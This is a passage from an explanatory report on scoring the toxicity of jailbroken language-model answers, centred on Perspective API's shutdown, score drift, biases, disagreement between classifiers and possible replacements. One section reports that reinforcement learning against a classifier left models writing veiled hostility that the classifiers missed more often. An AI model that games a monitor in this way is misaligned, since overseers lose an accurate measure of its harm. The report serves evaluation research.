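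A permissive model such as Dolphin offers a partial check on the missing cell of the table, since it should answer requests for toxic text with or without the jailbreak. The difference between its two averages would measure the jailbreak's effect on those requests. But the effect might be larger or smaller in a model with different training, because that model might play the same crude character more or less strongly.

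## Perspective API: what depends on the toxicity classifier

Most studies that score jailbroken answers use Perspective API, so their results depend on this classifier as well as on the model and the jailbreak. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will close the service on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another. After the closure, nobody will be able to recheck published scores or score new text in the same way.

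Perspective's closure affects a large body of research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Some detectors in garak, a program for testing language models, also need access to Perspective.

### How Jigsaw trained the classifier

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw made the original training data. Crowdworkers rated comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The raters also marked whether each comment had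 other attributes, such as being insulting or threatening, and Jigsaw trained separate models on these labels.

The service has six main attributes, each with its own score.

| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive language, with less weight on mild rudeness |
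| Identity attack | Hostility towards people because of their identity, such as their religion |
| Insult | Insulting or inflammatory remarks about a person or group |
| Profanity | Swearing and obscene language |
| Threat | A stated intention to hurt someone |

The attributes overlap, and one abusive sentence can score high on all six. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never explained how the other five relate to toxicity as a whole.

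Jigsaw later built a larger, multilingual model. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), Jigsaw first trained it on about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mixed with web pages in many languages. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million labelled records derived from text that clients had sent to the service. These records were heavily skewed towards English.

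Perspective can score the same content differently in different languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model could therefore seem more toxic in one language than in another even if it wrote the same things in both.

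Perspective's training text also came largely from people arguing online, and a chatbot's answers can read very differently. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of how to provoke toxic replies from chatbots, compared Perspective's decisions with the majority view of three of its authors. By that standard, only 53% of the texts Perspective flagged were toxic, and it caught 64% of the toxic texts. The paper still describes Perspective as accurate enough for the study's purposes.

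### What a score of 0.6 means

Perspective's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of a comment that scores 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. By the same reading, a score of 0.6 means that 6 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic, regardless of how strongly they object to it.

A mild insult that almost everyone finds rude can therefore score 0.9, while a vicious remark in coded language can score 0.3 if only three readers in ten understand it. Average scores have the same limitation. GPT-4's jailbroken answers in TrustLLM averaged nearly three times ChatGLM2's score, which means only that readers would probably call more of them toxic, not that they were nearly three times as abusive.

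Even the reading as a probability is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues point to Jigsaw's technical documentation from 2017, which describes adjusting the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If so, a score *s* is correct only where half the text is toxic. Where the toxic share is *b*, the odds that a text is toxic become

*s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*).

For a score of 0.6, the first factor is 1.5. If 5% of a model's ordinary answers are toxic, the odds that an answer with this score is toxic are about 0.08, a probability of 7%. If 80% of its answers are toxic under a jailbreak that makes it swear, the probability is 86% for the same score. These figures are only illustrative, because the correction assumes that the toxic and non-toxic answers otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, and Jigsaw has replaced the model since 2017. A tester can check the scores by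 having people rate a sample of answers from each condition.

Perspective may also score long answers inaccurately. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The continuations in the original RealToxicityPrompts study were much shorter than that, but DecodingTrust's could reach roughly 600 characters of English, and a jailbroken chat answer can run to several paragraphs. If the limit applied, an answer that began with a polite disclaimer and turned abusive later would get a low score. A jailbreak that forces the model to open with swearing would raise the score, because the scored part would contain all the swearing and little of the answer.

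### Updates that changed old results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly to keep up with new slurs and correct biases. Researchers could not choose an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by scoring old text with Perspective again.

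They began with the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the highest of the dataset's four bands, only about 5,200 still scored that high.

Many of these changes corrected mistakes. The score for the start of a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 in 2020 to 0.01. Scores for some prompts with unusual compound swear words rose, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. Perspective had probably become a better classifier, but its new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

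The updates also changed the order of models in HELM, the Stanford benchmark suite. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved responses of its 37 models in April 2023, about six months after its launch. The share of responses classified as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but so many models had similar shares that it moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

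Papers that copy results from earlier papers can also end up comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, the figure was 0.236. The UDDIA paper had taken its results for other methods from an older study, which used a different version of Perspective. After rescoring, UDDIA compared less favorably with those methods than it had in its own paper.

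The drift may also help explain why GPT-3 scored lower on non-toxic prompts in DecodingTrust than it had in 2020, because updates to Perspective generally lowered scores over that period.

In a jailbreak study, a model may seem to improve between two tests because the classifier has changed. The tester can rule this out by scoring the old answers again alongside the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. Neither measure will work with Perspective from 2027.

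Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets. Researchers can use them to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text. The archive has no scores for answers that nobody scored before the API's closure.

Hartmann and colleagues also warn of circularity when developers filter training data with Perspective and researchers then use it to score the resulting model. Suppose the classifier misses veiled insults and wrongly flags harmless text in African-American English. Filtering removes the harmless text and keeps the insults. The trained model then gets a good score partly because the classifier also misses the veiled insults in its output. The argument is sound, but it rests on a review of published work, and Hartmann and colleagues did not train models to measure the size of the effect.

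### Four classifiers on the same answers

The loss of one classifier would matter less if classifiers largely agreed. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts from four benchmarks (RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer) and ran a classifier from each benchmark on every response. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study used no jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how toxic current models are, but they are more useful as a test of the classifiers.

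The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier had a kappa of 0.331 on RealToxicityPrompts and between 0.08 and 0.12 on the other three benchmarks. Kappa between Perspective and either of the remaining two classifiers never exceeded 0.022.

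Some of this disagreement is harmless because HarmBench's classifier judges whether the model carried out a harmful request, not whether its response was rude. The 0.331 figure is more worrying because both classifiers are meant to detect abusive language.

When toxic text is rare, two classifiers can have high raw agreement despite this kind of conflict. If each flags 20 of 1,000 responses but only seven of the same ones, they agree on 97.4% of the responses, yet kappa is only about 0.34. *Why So Toxic?* reports 96.1% agreement between Perspective and the open classifier ToxicBert, which is therefore weak evidence that either could replace the other.

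Gugg and colleagues also changed the prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote them to fit finance, chemical engineering, sports or social media while keeping any harmful intent. In another, the models had to summarize each prompt instead of responding to it. For the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the table shows the share of responses that Perspective flagged.

| Model | Original task | Rewritten for finance | Summarization |
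|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 5.9% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2% | 0% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.9% | 0.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.5% | 0% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 0% | 21.3% |

All four subject areas significantly lowered the flagged share across the models combined, and the technical ones lowered it most. Gugg and colleagues infer that Perspective misses toxicity in specialist vocabulary. That is plausible, but the models may also have written milder text about finance, or GPT-4o may have softened the prompts when rewriting them. Another language model rated most of the rewritten prompts highly, but nobody rated the responses. The test had only about 220 toxic prompts, so 3.2% is about seven responses.

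The increase under summarization is much larger and appeared in every model except Llama 2. This is probably because the models were told to capture the core intent of the input without omitting anything, and an accurate summary of an abusive sentence tends to repeat the abuse. Perspective then scores the repeated words as if they were the model's own. On HarmBench, where the classifier checks for compliance, the same change of task lowered Mistral's rate of harmful responses from 89% to 13%.

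### Refusals that repeat the request

A refusal can repeat abusive words too. A model may reply that it will not call someone's sister a worthless idiot. Perspective receives only that reply, without the request or the speaker's purpose, so it cannot identify the reply as a refusal. The nearest published evidence is about counterspeech, which answers hateful remarks and often quotes them. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective tends to label counterspeech as hateful.

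Refusals that quote the request could greatly distort a model's overall toxicity score. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests and its compliant answers average 0.70. If all its refusals score 0.03, its overall score is 0.043. If one refusal in ten quotes the request and scores 0.50, the overall score roughly doubles to 0.089, although the model has not written any more abuse.

The effect on worst-case measures is far greater. If a model never complies but has a one-in-ten chance of quoting the request in each refusal, 93% of prompts will get at least one refusal that quotes the request in 25 attempts. The model's toxicity probability would be 93%, and its expected maximum toxicity about 0.47. A model that gave the same short apology every time would score close to zero on both. Newer models explain their refusals more often, so they may have more chances to repeat what they are refusing.

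Refusals can also score too high just because they name a group. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a sentence in which a Black woman agrees with a previous comment scored 32%, while the same sentence from a French man scored 3%. Jigsaw tried to correct this bias by adding harmless text about various identities to the training data. Where the bias persists, a model may seem more hostile to one group than another even if its refusals to insult them are equally polite.

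Conditional toxicity avoids these problems if the tester identifies refusals correctly. For overall toxicity, the tester should read the highest-scoring refusals. Rescoring each refusal without the words it quotes from the request would show how much of its score came from them.

### Polite hostility

Perspective can also miss hostility when the wording is polite. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for replies that implied something toxic without using openly toxic words. In one example, the model answered a remark about child labour by praising the skills that factory children had gained. Three people labelled each reply, and 57% of replies counted as toxic. The researchers then measured how many of the toxic replies each classifier missed.

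| Classifier | Toxic replies missed |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 96.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 96.7% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 75.1% |
| Classifier trained on attempts to provoke chatbots | 64.1% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as a judge | 58.5% |

By comparison, Perspective missed only 14.1% of a set of tweets that contained openly offensive words.

Part of the failure comes from a difference in definitions, because Perspective is supposed to detect rudeness. About a third of the toxic replies offended the user, but most of the others expressed discrimination or agreed with something toxic. Calm approval of child labour, for example, may be repugnant without being rude. The test also prompted GPT-3.5 for veiled toxicity, so it does not show how often the model writes this way unprompted.

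The result still matters for measuring the effects of RLHF. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are openly abusive and another 10% are politely hostile. At the miss rates above, Perspective flags about 8.9% of all answers. If training then makes the open abuse polite but no less hostile, the flagged share falls to 0.7%. Measured toxicity drops by 93%, although a fifth of the answers are as hostile as before. Counting refusals would not reveal this, because the model complied every time. A jailbreak might not reveal it either, since it could draw out more of the same polite hostility, which Perspective would also score low.

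Wen and colleagues ran one experiment that is close to ordinary RLHF. They took a model already trained to write veiled toxicity and used reinforcement learning to penalise it whenever one classifier found its replies toxic. The share of replies that people considered toxic fell from 54.0% to 20.9%, but the five classifiers now missed an average of 86.3% of the toxic replies, up from 76.7%. Multiplying the share of replies that were toxic by the share of those detected gives a fall in detected toxicity from about 12.6% of replies to 2.9%. This is a drop of 77%, compared with a 61% drop in the share of replies that people considered toxic.

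Better training data can help classifiers detect toxicity. Wen and colleagues trained a small open classifier on 4,000 labelled examples of veiled toxicity, and it detected 82% of GPT-3.5's toxic replies. But some of those examples came from GPT-3.5, so the classifier might do worse on other models. The 82% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless replies the classifier would flag.

### Replacing Perspective

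None of the available replacements is clearly better in every respect.

| Scorer | Repeatability | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | High if the tester keeps the same version | Low | Learned from Jigsaw's public data, and tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Low, because the model behind its general name can change | Free to use | A fixed set of 13 categories |
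| Open safety models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | High if the tester fixes both version and instructions | Moderate | The definition of harm in the tester's instructions |
| General language model as judge | Low, unless the tester can fix the model and its instructions | A charge per answer, or the cost of running the model | The judge's own training and the wording of its instructions |
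| Human raters | Moderate, since raters disagree | High | The raters' backgrounds and experiences |

Open classifiers solve the problem of unannounced updates, because anyone can save a copy and run it again, but they still make errors. Detoxify's training data came from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably makes some of the same mistakes as Perspective. A saved copy will also become less accurate as slurs and coded language change. When developers update an open classifier, testers can at least run both versions on the same answers and report the difference.

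Some open classifiers also measure severity, which Perspective did not. Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* describes Celadon, which rates severity from 0 to 3 in each of several categories and runs on an ordinary processor. For many questions about jailbroken answers, a severity rating would be more useful than a probability of toxicity.

Language-model judges can take account of context, including the request that a refusal quotes. One also did best on Wen and colleagues' veiled toxicity, though it still missed more than half. However, a judge's results can change sharply with its underlying model, as those of StrongREJECT's judge did in *JailMeter*'s 2026 tests. AILuminate's judge also wrongly flagged many acceptable responses to jailbreaks in 2025. Both judges were assessing harm or compliance. A toxicity judge might do better, but its developers would have to show that. Hartmann and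 colleagues ask researchers who use language-model judges to publish the judges' settings and instructions.

Researchers still check the other methods against human ratings, even though raters disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* links such disagreements to people's experiences, culture and political views. Research listed by Jigsaw found that raters' identities significantly affect how they label comments about identity. A tester should therefore report who the raters were and how often they disagreed. Pozzobon and colleagues say that reading highly toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm.

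Human raters cost too much for the largest tests but not for many jailbreak studies. At the $25 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, rating an answer would cost about $0.63 if each answer needs three ratings of 30 seconds. Rating DecodingTrust's 60,000 responses per model and system prompt would cost about $37,500, while rating GPT-4's 99 or so compliant answers in TrustLLM would cost about $62. People could read every compliant answer from the models that refuse most, because those models produce the fewest.

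Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or reporting calibrated open classifiers alongside them. Researchers who have saved jailbroken answers can also score them with both Perspective and its replacement before the end of December. The archive of public datasets is a poor substitute, because a replacement that matches Perspective on online comments may not match it on a chatbot's role play or refusals.
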